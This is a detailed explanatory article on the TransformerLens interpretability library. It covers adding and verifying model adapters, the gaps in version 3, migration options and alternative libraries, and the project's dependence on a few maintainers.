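The contributor first reads two Hugging Face files, one with the model's settings and one with its code, to learn how the layers fit together, where normalisation happens, which parts have biases and how attention works. They then pick the most similar existing adapter and list every difference from it. According to the guide, people waste the most time by writing code before they understand the architecture.

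The first part of the adapter records general facts about the model. For Llama, these include RMSNorm, rotary positions and a gated MLP, in which an extra set of weights controls how much of each value passes through. The contributor also has to give Hugging Face's name for the tiny constant that prevents division by zero during normalisation. This constant has at least four names across different models, and giving the wrong one is a common mistake.

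The mapping table compares the names in the guide's Llama example with those of EXAONE 3.5, an LG model whose adapter is in the TransformerLens repository.

| Part | Name in TransformerBridge | Llama | EXAONE 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token embedding | `embed` | `model.embed_tokens` | `transformer.wte` |
| List of layers | `blocks` | `model.layers` | `transformer.h` |
| Attention output | `attn.o` | `o_proj` | `out_proj` |
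| MLP gate | `mlp.gate` | `gate_proj` | `c_fc_0` |
| MLP input | `mlp.in` | `up_proj` | `c_fc_1` |
| MLP output | `mlp.out` | `down_proj` | `c_proj` |
| Final normalisation | `ln_final` | `model.norm` | `transformer.ln_f` |

The contributor must also describe how to split the weight matrices into heads. In the old core, each model's conversion code did this. Now, for models with separate query, key and value matrices, one line calls a shared function that does it. The function needs the right number of key and value heads. If the contributor leaves that number out for a model with grouped attention, the function assumes one key head and one value head per query head, and verification later fails with confusing errors about array shapes.

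A few models need more than this. Gemma multiplies its token embeddings by the square root of the model's width, which is about 45 for a width of 2,048. Hugging Face's code applies this factor when the model runs, but compatibility mode works from the stored weights, so the adapter has to build the factor into them. If it doesn't, the model stops working correctly when somebody turns on compatibility mode.

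Finally, the contributor registers the adapter so that the loader can find it. In May 2026 the contributing page listed two places to do this. By June, the more detailed guide listed four, partly because the project had begun to keep a catalogue of models and generate reports from it. An automated test now checks that the main lists match.

### What verification checks

The contributor then runs a program called `verify_models` on up to five published models that use the architecture, preferably with no more than 7 billion weights each. Testing several sizes can reveal mistakes that testing only one would miss. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.benchmarks.main_benchmark module* describes most of the phases, and the contributing guide gives the pass marks.

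| Phase | What it tests | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The bridge against the Hugging Face model | 100% |
| 2 | Hooks and gradients, and the bridge against HookedTransformer | 75% |
| 3 | The same with processed weights | 75% |
| 4 | Quality of generated text, scored with GPT-2 Medium | None |
| 7 | Image input, for models that accept it | 75% |
| 8 | Audio input, for models that accept it | 75% |

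Phases 5 and 6 are optional tests of separate weight-processing steps. Phase 1 is the strictest and compares individual parts of the model as well as its final output. For Arcee's Trinity-Nano, a model with 6 billion weights, Phase 1 checked 499 parts.

To tell rounding error from a bug, the project's developers also repeat the comparison with 64-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones. A difference that shrinks by about eight orders of magnitude came from rounding, while one that stays the same size indicates a bug.

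The creation guide's recommended command skips the comparison with HookedTransformer. This makes sense for a new architecture, which HookedTransformer usually cannot run, but the omission also let the GLM and StarCoder2 faults in compatibility mode go undetected.

### Supported models and verified models

The 9,000 models that Larson announced at launch were expected to load, but far fewer had passed verification. The repository's history records both counts for July 2026, before and after the developers added a large group of adapters.

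| | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Supported models | 13,252 | 15,585 |
| Verified models | 1,066 | 1,109 |
| Share verified | 8.0% | 7.1% |
| Hugging Face architectures without an adapter | 514 | 484 |

A program finds supported models by searching Hugging Face for models whose architecture has an adapter. It skips models with few downloads unless they come from the organisation that created the model family. The number of supported models can therefore jump without anybody testing the new ones, which is why the verified share fell even though the developers verified more models.

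A low share is less worrying than it looks, because most of these models are variants of others. If Llama 3.1 8B passes, a fine-tuned version with the same architecture will probably work too. By default, the *transformer_lens.tools.model_registry.verify_models module* tests the ten most downloaded untested models for each architecture, so testing also concentrates on the models people are most likely to use.

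But differences between variants can matter. The registry listed 11 MPT models as verified, yet a group of other MPT models failed to load because their configuration files spelled the architecture `MptForCausalLM` and TransformerLens recognised only `MPTForCausalLM`. Related models can also treat the start token differently.

The compatibility table in TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Models* lists each model's status, text quality, verification date and any notes. The loader's `check_model_support` function also reports whether a model is supported and verified. A low text score does not necessarily mean a fault. Meta's translation model M2M100 scored 38.6 because the test did not specify a target language, although the model's output was identical to Hugging Face's. The table's scores apply only to English.

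Even a verified model may have a known problem. When the developers added Google's VaultGemma, turning on compatibility mode shifted its logits by 9.6, even with every weight-processing step switched off. They excluded phase 3 for that architecture, recorded the fault for later and marked the model as verified because it passed the remaining phases. Researchers who need processed weights should therefore check the phase 3 result as well as the status.

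### What was missing at launch

The new loader could not yet split a model across several GPUs. Larson expected to leave some of this work to Hugging Face, whose library can already do it. By mid-2026 the loader accepted Hugging Face's `device_map` option and had regained `n_devices` and `n_ctx`. It warned users who used `n_ctx` to set a text length beyond the model's default. `first_n_layers` and `move_to_device` were still missing.

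Quantised models store their weights in fewer bits, often 8 or 4, to save memory. At launch, users could load such a model through Hugging Face and pass it to the bridge, but Larson's team had yet to document and test the process. The loader's documentation now describes it, but support still depends on the format. The developers could not load Mistral's Ministral 3 in the 8-bit format of its main release, so they verified a 16-bit version instead.

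State-space models such as Mamba took more work. They keep a running summary of the text and update it with each new token, instead of attending to earlier tokens. Larson described the launch versions as rough proofs of concept. TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/model_bridge/architecture_adapter.py* shows that in May these architectures could skip `verify_models` entirely, because it required hooks and weights that only transformers have. They relied on separate tests, and the two versions of Mamba had 81 of these by June.

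By early September `verify_models` covered Mamba and several hybrids, which mix attention layers with state-space ones. The developers had also fixed a bug in how hybrids generated text, and the output of NVIDIA's Nemotron-H then exactly matched Hugging Face's. The README still lists support for state-space models as experimental. State-space layers have no attention patterns, so many existing analyses do not apply to them, although TransformerLens can calculate a rough equivalent of these patterns for Mamba-2.

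### Writing adapters with Claude

At launch, Larson was working on a tool that would use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to generate the foundation of an adapter from an architecture's name. A contributor would then finish the adapter. He hoped to eventually automate the whole process.

By the end of the summer, Claude had helped write dozens of complete adapters, which were submitted in one pull request, "Architecture Gaps Fable Sweep". Most of the changes in it list Claude Fable 5 as co-author. The new architectures include translation and speech models, one that processes DNA sequences, and several that generate text by repeatedly refining a whole passage. It is unclear whether the developers used Larson's planned tool or a general coding agent, though they had added instructions for such agents to the repository shortly before.

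Much of the work was careful. When the last token that IBM's Bamba generated in one test differed from Hugging Face's, the notes in the TransformerLens repository explained the difference with measurements on the tiny untrained model used for the test. Hugging Face's own results varied by 0.019 at an attention layer depending on whether the model reused stored calculations, while the two highest-scoring tokens were only 0.0027 apart. The bridge exactly matched the model it wrapped.

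The work also uncovered a serious bug in the bridge. Dropout randomly switches off some activations during training to make a network more robust, and it should stop when training ends. The bridge's wrappers stayed in training mode, so some models with dropout could give different results each time a researcher ran the same text. The bug surfaced only because a small test version of ByteDance's Seed-OSS had dropout in its settings.

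The first checks missed other mistakes. The adapter for Arcee's Trinity models passed on a tiny model with random weights, which hid an error in the weight processing. On the real Trinity-Nano, compatibility mode raised the loss from 2.34 to 10.87, because the processing did not account for the fact that these models, like OLMo 2, normalise each layer's output. Several of the new adapters have passed only on tiny models with random weights, because the published models were too large for the developers' computers.

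The adapters also repeated a lot of code. After a review, the developers combined six related ones for translation, summarisation and dialogue models, cutting them from 948 lines to 282. The six now share one description of the architecture and differ in five settings, which is close to Meyer's 2024 idea of shared configuration.

Claude can save much more time in writing an adapter than in checking it, because Larson still has to review contributions that people write with Claude. With help from Claude Sonnet 4.6, one contributor added a way to load saved results for an analysis tool. Larson's review led to several corrections, including one to code that looked for fields missing from real files.

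### Has the backlog gone?

The bridge has removed most of the work that kept people waiting for models in versions 1 and 2. Adding OLMoE to the old core took 18 months and at least six people. FlexOlmo, a later model from the same institute, combines OLMo 2's layers with OLMoE-style experts, and its adapter mainly replaces one part of the OLMo 2 adapter. At launch, Larson wrote that only a handful of frequently requested models still lacked support. The summer's additions roughly tripled the number of architecture families in the README.

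New architectures keep appearing, though, so the work of adding adapters has no natural end. In the July update, 49 architectures left the project's list of those without an adapter and 19 joined it. Many of the remaining 484 probably have few users, so the list is a poor measure of unmet demand.

Verification is now the slower step. Phase 1 needs two copies of a model in memory, so a model with 7 billion weights takes about 56 GB at the usual 32-bit precision. In July the developers could test models of up to about 10 billion weights on ordinary processors, though some smaller models ran out of time. All seven published FlexOlmo models were too large, so the developers tested a tiny version they had built. Somebody has to provide larger machines to solve this, since more adapters will not help.

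The bridge also depends more closely on Hugging Face than the old core did. Each adapter refers to parts of Hugging Face's code by name, so a renamed part can break it. During the summer the developers updated the names of Mamba's layers for version 5.13 and repaired the Mixtral adapter after Hugging Face renamed a block. They can fix such problems quickly, and a missing name often causes an obvious error. A change in how Hugging Face calculates attention is more dangerous, because the bridge may keep using its own older version.

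Running phase 1 again would usually catch this, but by default `verify_models` selects only models that have not yet passed, so a developer has to request a repeat test. A model verified in July may therefore behave differently with a November version of Hugging Face Transformers. Researchers who depend on exact activations should repeat the comparison with their installed version.

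## Choosing whether to depend on TransformerLens

Someone whose course, software or published code uses TransformerLens can stay on the version it was written for, move to version 3, keep a private copy or switch to another library. The best choice depends mostly on whether they need newer models and whether anyone still has time to work on the project.

### How many projects use it

Sheikh Abdur Raheem Ali's figure of more than 500 public repositories dates from mid-2025. He does not explain in his Manifund comment how he counted them, but he probably used GitHub's list of public repositories that name the package in their dependency files. If so, his figure includes abandoned projects and leaves out private code.

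PyPI's records can't confirm the number because they count downloads, not projects. Depscope listed 19,350 weekly downloads for TransformerLens at the end of April 2026. One project's automated tests can download a library many times a day, while a researcher may install it once and use it for a year. Some downloads don't come from pip, the standard installer. *Analyzing PyPI package downloads*, a guide for Python developers, includes an example for another package in which about 14% of a month's 2.1 million downloads came through other programs.

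Many people also install TransformerLens indirectly, because SAELens depends on it. Depscope's *sae-lens* page shows 18,241 weekly downloads, 94% of the TransformerLens figure. The true overlap is probably smaller, since the two figures may come from different weeks and pip often reuses a stored copy. Still, a breaking change in TransformerLens could affect many SAELens users.

Ali's figure is plausible, but it is only a rough guide to how many projects a breaking change would affect.

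### Staying on one version

Pinning the version takes the least work and suits a finished paper. Specifying `transformer_lens==2.16.1` installs exactly that release. The looser `transformer_lens~=2.0`, which the TransformerLens README gives for people on Python 3.8 or 3.9, accepts any 2.x release but not 3.0. The looser form brings in bug fixes, but those can change results, so the exact form is better for reproducing a published figure. The author should also record the versions of PyTorch and Hugging Face Transformers.

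The drawback of staying on an old release is that its errors remain. According to the notes for version 2.2.0, which Safety reproduces, everyone should update immediately because models had become more accurate. Version 2.15.1 corrected Llama's rotary encoding, according to the TransformerLens release notes, so a project fixed at 2.15.0 still has the error and its users get no warning. An old release can also prevent a project from using newer versions of other software. Until version 2.14.1, for example, TransformerLens set an upper limit on the PyTorch version.

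The ARENA course can probably stay on an old version. Its students write GPT-2 from scratch, study induction heads (attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text) and reproduce the name-completion circuit that Wang and colleagues found. None of this requires a recent model. Moving to the new loader would require checking every exercise and solution, including those on direct logit attribution, which can give wrong results with unprocessed weights. But if the course stays on the old version, students will learn HookedTransformer, which Larson intends to remove in version 4, and will have to learn the new loader afterwards.

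### Moving to version 3

A project can install version 3 and keep calling HookedTransformer. NeuronScope, a command-line tool that traces which parts of a model affect its answer to one prompt, does this. When it was described, installing it also installed TransformerLens 3.6.0, but it could load only the 249 model names and aliases that HookedTransformer accepts. This approach requires little new code, but the project can't use the thousands of models that only TransformerBridge supports, and it will stop working when HookedTransformer is removed.

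Switching to TransformerBridge takes more checking than rewriting of code. The TransformerLens migration guide lists text generation, attention weights, caching and hooks as working the same way, and it sets no firm deadline for moving. Larson has promised that code written for 3.0 will keep working throughout the 3.x series, so a project that moves now should not need rewriting again before version 4.

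SAELens supports both cores. HookedSAETransformer, the class that Meyer removed from TransformerLens in version 2.0, runs on the old core, HookedTransformer, and lets a researcher switch off one learned concept to see how the model's output changes. HookedTransformer could not load Google's Gemma 3, so the developers added a second class, SAETransformerBridge, with similar commands. In early April 2026, two weeks before the stable version 3, SAELens' *Usage Guide* labelled this class a beta. It recommended the older class for models that both could load, such as GPT-2 and Gemma 2, because the older class had more mature support. That advice may have changed since.

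Version 3's unprocessed weights are an advantage for work with sparse autoencoders. Most sparse autoencoders are trained on a model's original activations, and HookedTransformer's default processing can make them fail, so SAELens users had to load models with a special command that turned the processing off. Someone moving such an experiment to TransformerBridge should usually leave compatibility mode off, but someone using direct logit attribution should turn it on.

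SAELens also depends on TransformerLens less than its installation list suggests. Its autoencoders are ordinary PyTorch modules. Each one for Gemma 2 2B takes 2,304 activations per token, which can come directly from Hugging Face or from another library. If TransformerLens stopped working, SAELens would lose its most convenient classes, but researchers could still use the autoencoders.

### Keeping a private copy

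TransformerLens has an MIT licence, which lets anyone copy and change the code. With a private copy, a team can fix a bug or add a model without waiting for Larson. But the team then has to merge useful fixes from the official version and repair whatever breaks when Hugging Face or PyTorch changes.

Such a copy can easily become hard to reproduce. A package list from the University of Maryland, Baltimore gives exact versions for PyTorch and most other software, but for TransformerLens it gives only a temporary folder on a Windows computer. The copy probably dates from the version 2 series, because the list also has Hugging Face Transformers 4.52.4 and TransformerLens 3 requires at least 5.4.0. Nobody else can install the copy from that path or tell which fixes it includes. Keeping it in a repository and recording the exact commit would solve both problems.

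For most bugs, sending a fix to the official project is better than keeping a private copy. A contributor called mntss did this with the Llama fix in version 2.15.1. A Hugging Face account with the same username hosts many of the files for circuit-tracer, a library built on TransformerLens, so the fix probably came from someone who needed it for that project. A private copy makes more sense when a team needs a change that the maintainers won't accept, or wants to keep developing HookedTransformer after version 4.

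### Building on something else

circuit-tracer uses TransformerLens for some models and another library, NNsight, for others. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, describe how it finds the concepts inside a model that led to a particular answer and draws them as a graph. When they asked Gemma 2 for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it gave "Austin" a probability of 44%. They suppressed the features for Texas and strengthened those for California, after which "Sacramento" led with 30% and "Austin" fell to 9%.

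By default, circuit-tracer runs these experiments on a HookedTransformer with extra functions. Hanna and colleagues wrote that new models could be added to TransformerLens "relatively easily", but they also built a second version on NNsight to cover the rest of Hugging Face's language models. circuit-tracer needs the NNsight version for Gemma 3. Its developers still call that version experimental and warn that it is slower, uses more memory and may lack some functions. They also have to maintain both versions. The extra work was probably worthwhile for them, because a tool for studying new models is much less useful if it can't load them.

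reward-lens avoids TransformerLens altogether. It examines reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. Where a language model produces logits, a reward model produces a single number:

r = w · h + b,

where *h* is the final residual stream, *w* is a learned list of weights and *b* is a constant. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, explains that TransformerLens's main analysis tools assume a set of logits, so they do not fit such a model. He built on Hugging Face's code directly, which lets his library load reward models with unusual final layers.

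Without TransformerLens, Nadaf had to write his own hooks. He also had to write an adapter system with ten functions, because Llama, Mistral and Gemma 2 use different names for their parts, a problem TransformerLens solves with its own adapters. Version 3 of TransformerLens came out the same month and can wrap an already loaded model, so it might have saved him some of this work. But he would still have needed new analysis tools, and his choice seems reasonable because his library studies exactly the part of its models that differs from language models.

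### NNsight, nnterp and pyvene

Most researchers who leave TransformerLens do not need to write their own hooks. The table compares three alternatives with version 3.

| Library | Whose model code runs | How uniform the interface is | Who is behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens 3 | Hugging Face's, with attention often recomputed | Common names, down to single heads | Jonah Larson, with Bryce Meyer also listed |
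| NNsight | Hugging Face's | Each model keeps its own names | A team linked to the National Deep Inference Facility |
| nnterp | Hugging Face's, through NNsight | Common names for the larger parts | Clément Dumas |
| pyvene | The original PyTorch model's | One format for describing interventions | Zhengxuan Wu and seven co-authors |

NNsight lets researchers write code that reads or changes a model's activations while the original model runs. It works with almost any Hugging Face language model, but scripts have to use each model's own names for its parts. Its associated facility runs large models on its own servers for researchers who lack the hardware. Other developers have built on NNsight. *INTERPRETO* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) presents a library for explaining models' predictions, which uses NNsight to extract activations.

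With pyvene, a researcher specifies in advance which part of the model to change and how, and the library makes the change. Wu and colleagues presented it in a 2024 paper. The paper's author list doesn't show who maintains the code now, so anyone considering pyvene should check how recently its maintainers published a release or answered an issue.

Evidence on speed conflicts. Dumas cites tests by NNsight's developers in which NNsight was at least as fast as TransformerLens and used less memory, but circuit-tracer's developers report the opposite for their own software. That software traces effects backwards from thousands of features, so ordinary experiments may give a different result. A project that needs speed should time its own workload.

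#### What nnterp offers

Dumas saw a trade-off between TransformerLens's uniform interface and NNsight's exact model behaviour, and he wrote nnterp to offer both. It runs models through NNsight and gives their main parts the same names, so `model.layers_output[5]` works for GPT-2, Llama and Gemma.

The library also tests each model when a user loads it. The tests check that:

- each part returns an array of the expected shape;
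- attention probabilities add up to 1, if the user has turned them on;
- changing an activation changes the output;
- skipping layers has the expected effect on later ones.

These tests caught the change in Hugging Face Transformers 4.54 on the day it came out, before it could cause silent errors for nnterp's users. Dumas describes them as sanity checks, not proof that a model is correct. A hook that reads the wrong array might still pass if that array has the right shape.

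According to its paper, nnterp covers more than 50 model variants. Four of the 26 model classes in the paper's appendix did not yet have full support for attention probabilities. Even where that support works, a new Hugging Face release can break it by renaming a variable in the attention code.

nnterp also gives less detailed access than TransformerLens. In October 2026, Dumas still listed access to queries, keys and values among the features he hoped to add. The experiment on GPT-2 Small that silenced one head's values therefore has no simple equivalent in nnterp. A researcher would have to use NNsight's own commands and GPT-2's own names for that step.

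#### Does the criticism of TransformerLens still hold?

Dumas's paper came out in November 2025, five months before the stable release of version 3. His criticism still applies to HookedTransformer, but much less to TransformerBridge, which also runs Hugging Face's code and gives its parts common names. In October 2026, nnterp's PyPI page still described TransformerLens as reimplementing transformers, although this was out of date for the loader that TransformerLens recommends.

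Some of the criticism still applies. TransformerBridge still recomputes attention for many architectures, so errors like the one in ERNIE 4.5 remain possible. It also switches models to the slower form of attention by default, whereas nnterp does this only when a user asks for attention probabilities, so someone who works with long texts and needs only the residual stream may prefer nnterp. nnterp also repeats its tests every time a model loads, while TransformerLens normally verifies a model once.

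Moving from TransformerBridge to nnterp would not remove the risk that a Hugging Face update breaks something, since both run its code.

### A worked example

Suppose a research group used direct logit attribution in version 2 to find which attention heads in Gemma 2 2B favour one answer over another, and now wants to repeat the analysis on Gemma 3 4B. The group cannot stay on version 2 for the new model, because HookedTransformer could not load it. If the group kept a private copy, it would have to write and check the Gemma 3 conversion itself. nnterp supports Gemma 3, but it does not offer the contributions of individual heads as standard, and the project needs them. TransformerBridge is therefore the best first choice.

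The group should start by saving the old setup, with exact package versions and the results for a few prompts. It can then install version 3 separately and run the old code there, still with HookedTransformer. If the results change at this stage, the cause is a newer package, not the new loader. Next, it should load Gemma 2 both ways and compare them:

```python
from transformer_lens import HookedTransformer
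from transformer_lens.model_bridge import TransformerBridge

old = HookedTransformer.from_pretrained("gemma-2-2b", device="cpu")
new = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers("google/gemma-2-2b", device="cpu")
new.enable_compatibility_mode()

tokens = old.to_tokens(text)
old_logits, old_cache = old.run_with_cache(tokens)
new_logits, new_cache = new.run_with_cache(tokens)

name = "blocks.12.hook_resid_post"
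difference = (old_cache[name] - new_cache[name]).norm()
print((old_logits - new_logits).abs().max())
print(difference / old_cache[name].norm())
```

The first number printed is the largest difference between any two logits. The second is the difference in the residual stream after the thirteenth layer, relative to the stream's size. Differences of around 0.0001 in the logits are probably rounding, while 0.1 would need an explanation. At least one text should be several thousand tokens long, because mistakes in rotary encoding or in Gemma's alternating attention may not appear in a short one. The group should also compare the scores for individual heads, because it plans to publish them.

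If Gemma 2 gives the same results both ways, the group can load Gemma 3. Gemma 3 has no HookedTransformer version to compare with, so the group should compare the unprocessed model's logits with Hugging Face's and then check that compatibility mode leaves the predictions unchanged. Each copy of the model takes about 16 GB of memory at 32-bit precision.

If everything matches, the group should use version 3 for both models, pin the exact versions of all three packages and keep the old setup for reproducing its earlier results. If only compatibility mode fails, the group can still use the unprocessed Gemma 3 model, as long as it includes the final normalisation's scale γ in its own calculation. If the unprocessed logits are wrong too, the group should report the fault and use NNsight for Gemma 3 until somebody fixes it.

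## Judging how much depends on one person

Repairing a library takes someone who understands its code and has permission to change it. Developers often describe a project's dependence on a few people by its truck factor, the smallest number of people who would have to be hit by a truck, or otherwise leave, before the project lacked the knowledge to continue. *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors* (Avelino, Passos and colleagues, 2016) traces the worry back to 1994, when an employee of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology wrote to Python's mailing list about a meeting where the main objection to using Python had been its dependence on its creator, Guido van Rossum.

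### Estimating a truck factor

Avelino and colleagues wrote a program that reads a project's history and gives each developer a score for every file they have worked on:

score = 3.293 + 1.098C + 0.164D − 0.321 ln(1 + A)

*C* is 1 if the developer created the file and 0 if not, *D* is the number of changes they made to it, and *A* is the number other people made. Developers count as authors of a file if they score at least 3.293 and more than three quarters of the file's highest score. The program then repeatedly removes the remaining developer with the most files, until fewer than half the files have an author. The truck factor is the number of developers it has removed.

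Suppose one person created a file and changed it five times, and another has since changed it ten times. The creator scores 4.44 and the other developer 4.36, so the program counts both as knowing the file, even if its creator left years ago. Six developers whom Avelino and colleagues surveyed objected to their project's results for this reason. *Knowledge Islands* (2024) describes a tool that replaces the formula with another measure of expertise, which had been more accurate in an earlier study.

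Nobody seems to have published a truck factor for TransformerLens, and an automatic estimate could easily mislead. When Meyer split one large file into many in 2024, he became the creator of the new files, including those with code that Nanda or others had written. The adapter files, one for most architectures, would cause a bigger problem. They resemble the installation recipes in Homebrew, a program for installing software on Macs. Avelino and colleagues calculated a truck factor of 250 for Homebrew when they included the thousands of recipes that people had contributed, and 2 when they left these out. Claude also helped write dozens of the TransformerLens adapters in a single pull request, so the person credited in the history may know them less well than someone who wrote them by hand. *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models* (2025) examines how AI-written code affects such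 estimates.

### How often projects survive losing their main developers

In 2016, Avelino and colleagues applied their method to 133 popular projects on GitHub. About 65% had a truck factor of 1 or 2, while Linux had 57. When they asked the projects' developers about the results, developers of 84% of the projects that gave a clear answer agreed, at least partly, that the method had found the main developers. Only 53% agreed that losing those people would put the project in trouble, and most of those who disagreed expected somebody else to take over.

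Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues (2019) studied how often projects lose all their main developers in *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects*, estimating truck factors year by year for 1,932 popular projects. They counted a project as having lost its main developers if none of them had made a change in the year before the project's most recent one. This had happened to 315 projects, or 16%. Of these, 128 (41%) survived, meaning that at least one new person came to know enough of the code to count as a main developer. In 86% of the survivors it was just one person, and in 64% that person emerged within a year.

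The true survival rate could be higher or lower. Avelino and colleagues chose the projects with the most stars on GitHub, required at least two years of history and left out any that their owners had labelled as unmaintained. These criteria removed many likely failures. But some projects that they counted as not surviving still received occasional work from minor contributors, with a median of 126 further changes.

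TransformerLens has probably never lost all its main developers in this sense. Nanda added support for Gemma 2 after Meyer took over, and Meyer helped Larson finish version 3.0. The 41% figure therefore does not measure the library's chance of surviving a handover like its past ones, which were easier than replacing people who had been gone for a year. Temporary absences are also common. *Myth* (2024) cites research on 18 open-source projects in which every core developer took at least one break. About 45% stopped contributing for a year or more, and developers who left had a 35% to 55% chance of coming back.

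### Four tests for TransformerLens

A truck factor doesn't account for permissions, money or reviewing, all of which have mattered in this library's history. The table shows the results of four practical tests for the last two handovers and for today. "Else" excludes the person who was taking over or who now has the job.

| Test | April 2024 | February 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who else can publish a release? | Unclear, though Nanda owned the repository | Probably Meyer | Possibly Meyer |
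| Who else understands the core? | Nanda, Bloom and several contributors | Meyer and Degen | Meyer, Degen and others who know parts of it |
| How long does the known funding last? | About a year | Probably ten months | Less than four weeks |
| How long do contributors wait? | Some missed several releases | 18 months in the worst known case | No overall figure |

#### Publishing

In practice, one person at a time has handled releases. Ecosyste.ms lists eight pull requests for new releases between about October 2024 and February 2025, and Meyer opened all of them.

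Larson has published releases since then, so publishing access has been passed on at least once. It is unclear whether Meyer kept his access or anyone else has it. In May 2024 the TransformerLens organisation's GitHub page listed no public members, and the README does not list who can publish.

#### Understanding the core

Pull requests give a rough idea of who was doing the work before the last handover. Of the 77 in the same Ecosyste.ms list, Meyer opened 33 and Degen 23, or 73% between them, and 15 other people opened the rest. These counts exaggerate how much the two men knew relative to everyone else, because eight of Meyer's pull requests were releases and nine of Degen's replaced the same way of writing matrix calculations in different parts of the code. But Meyer almost certainly knew the new core much better than Larson did when Larson took over. By November 2025 Meyer had opened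 289 pull requests to the library, according to Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / bryce13950 issue stats*, while Larson had only begun contributing that autumn.

There are no comparable counts for 2026, and no counts for any year of who reviews other people's work. The repository's history does show more people working on the new core. Daniel Dale changed how the bridge moves a model between processors, and someone working with Larson added an adapter for HRM-Text, an unusual recurrent model.

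Larson wanted contributors to be able to write adapters without knowing the bridge's internals well. This lets more people add models, but it doesn't help them repair the code that all the adapters share, such as weight processing. A fault in that code could affect many models at once, so how far the library depends on one person is better judged by how many people know the shared code than by how many can write adapters.

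#### Funding

At each handover, the library had known funding for no more than about a year ahead. It is now closer to the end of its known funding than it was at either handover, unless somebody has renewed the funding without announcing it.

#### Waiting for an answer

In the list from February 2025, 2 of Meyer's 33 pull requests were still open, compared with 4 of Degen's 23 and 7 of the 21 from everyone else. Three of those seven had been open for three months or more. Some may have been waiting for their authors to make changes, but the pattern is consistent with Meyer finishing his own work faster than he could review other people's.

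There is only scattered evidence for later periods. SourcePulse, a site that tracks open-source projects, lists TransformerLens's responsiveness as one week but does not define the term. The page names Meyer as maintainer, so the figure probably predates Larson. Under Larson, has9800's repair to the tests took less than a day to merge, but it was a small fix.

The amount of incoming work has grown considerably. GitHub numbers issues and pull requests in a single sequence, which advanced by 100 in the four months to February 2025 and probably by at least 100 a month in the summer of 2026. Many of these items may be the maintainers' own, and AI tools help with some of the work. But if Larson still reviews most contributions himself, his time probably limits how quickly people get an answer.

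### Resilient or fragile?

Nanda, Bloom and Meyer each gave up the lead role, and the library's largest redesign came later. This is good evidence that TransformerLens does not need its creator to run it. It is weaker evidence that the project could survive the sudden loss of a maintainer, because Bloom recruited Meyer before stepping down, Meyer stayed to help Larson, and no maintainer is known to have disappeared without warning.

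There is also a selection effect, since TransformerLens has three handovers to study only because it survived them. A similar library that was abandoned after its creator left would have no later maintainers to write about. Suppose 100 libraries each face three changes of maintainer, and each change has an even chance of ending the project. About 12 will survive all three. Anyone who studies one of those 12 will find only successful handovers, although half of all the handovers failed and the next one will still have an even chance of failing.

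Surviving three changes of maintainer would mean more if some libraries were sturdier than others. If half of the 100 libraries had a 90% chance of surviving each change and the other half had a 50% chance, about 85% of those that survived all three would be the sturdier kind. But the 85% figure depends on the share of sturdy libraries at the start, which nobody can learn from a single survivor. The 2019 study is more useful for this purpose because it includes projects that failed.

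The same events can also be used to argue that the project is fragile. Meyer and Larson came to the job through personal contacts, contributions piled up until one person had time for them, and the redesign changed hands before it was finished. If Meyer had not known a suitable engineer, or had become unreachable before Larson learned the new code, version 3.0 might have come out much later.

However, these features do not make TransformerLens unusual. In the 2019 sample, 57% of projects had a truck factor of 1, and most of those that recovered did so through one new developer. The library's history includes delays that could be blamed on its dependence on a single maintainer, but no such failures. A vulnerable project can have the same record through luck, so neither the lack of a failure nor the successful handovers are conclusive.

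If the project had lost Meyer in February 2026, Degen and Larson could probably have finished a release, since the test version was mostly complete, but with more gaps or mistakes. In the meantime, HookedTransformer would have kept working for the models it supported, and most existing research code would still have run. People who wanted to study newer models would have had to wait or use another library.

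Losing Larson and Meyer together would be much more serious. Hundreds of projects depend on TransformerLens, which would improve its chances of finding new maintainers. Of the 32 new main developers who told Avelino and colleagues why they had stepped in, 17 did so because they used the software themselves. But a researcher who needs the library for one paper may not want to spend years maintaining it. On this evidence, losing one maintainer is more likely to cause long delays than to end the project.

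### What would reduce the risk

Giving a second person permission to publish would guard against losing access to the accounts, an obstacle for people who revive projects. In the 2019 survey, 5 of the 27 new main developers who described their difficulties mentioned access to the main repository, usually because the previous maintainers were absent. For TransformerLens, the second person would need rights on both GitHub and PyPI, and should publish an occasional release to check that the process works without Larson.

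A written succession plan would help most if a maintainer disappeared without warning. It could list every account and who controls it, explain how to make a release, and name people willing to take over. Neither of Avelino and colleagues' surveys tested such plans, but there is some indirect support for them. When the researchers asked in 2016 what would soften the loss of main developers, documentation received 36 mentions, and an active community came next with 15. A developer on homebrew-cask, an add-on for Homebrew that had already lost its main author, credited thorough documentation and colleagues who were ready to teach newcomers the rules. On another project, dropwizard/metrics, issues went unanswered for a long time before somebody offered to replace the departed author, and a plan that named a successor might have shortened that wait.

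Overlapping terms, like Larson's months alongside Meyer, let the outgoing maintainer pass on knowledge that nobody has written down, including the reasons behind an unfinished design. In the 2019 survey, 12 of the 29 developers who said what had helped them named friendly and active owners or members, more than any other factor. All of them had worked on projects that survived, so their answers cannot show whether failed projects lacked such people. An overlap also has to begin while the outgoing maintainer still has time, and it requires either paying two people for a while or relying on one of them to volunteer.

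These measures would do little for contributors waiting for a review. They need a second reviewer with regular hours, but lack of time was the most common difficulty in the 2019 survey, with 7 of 27 mentions. Hiring staff is one solution. A developer on IPython, a tool for running Python interactively, told Avelino and colleagues that if its four main developers left, the project would hire more people. TransformerLens could not do that with its known funding.
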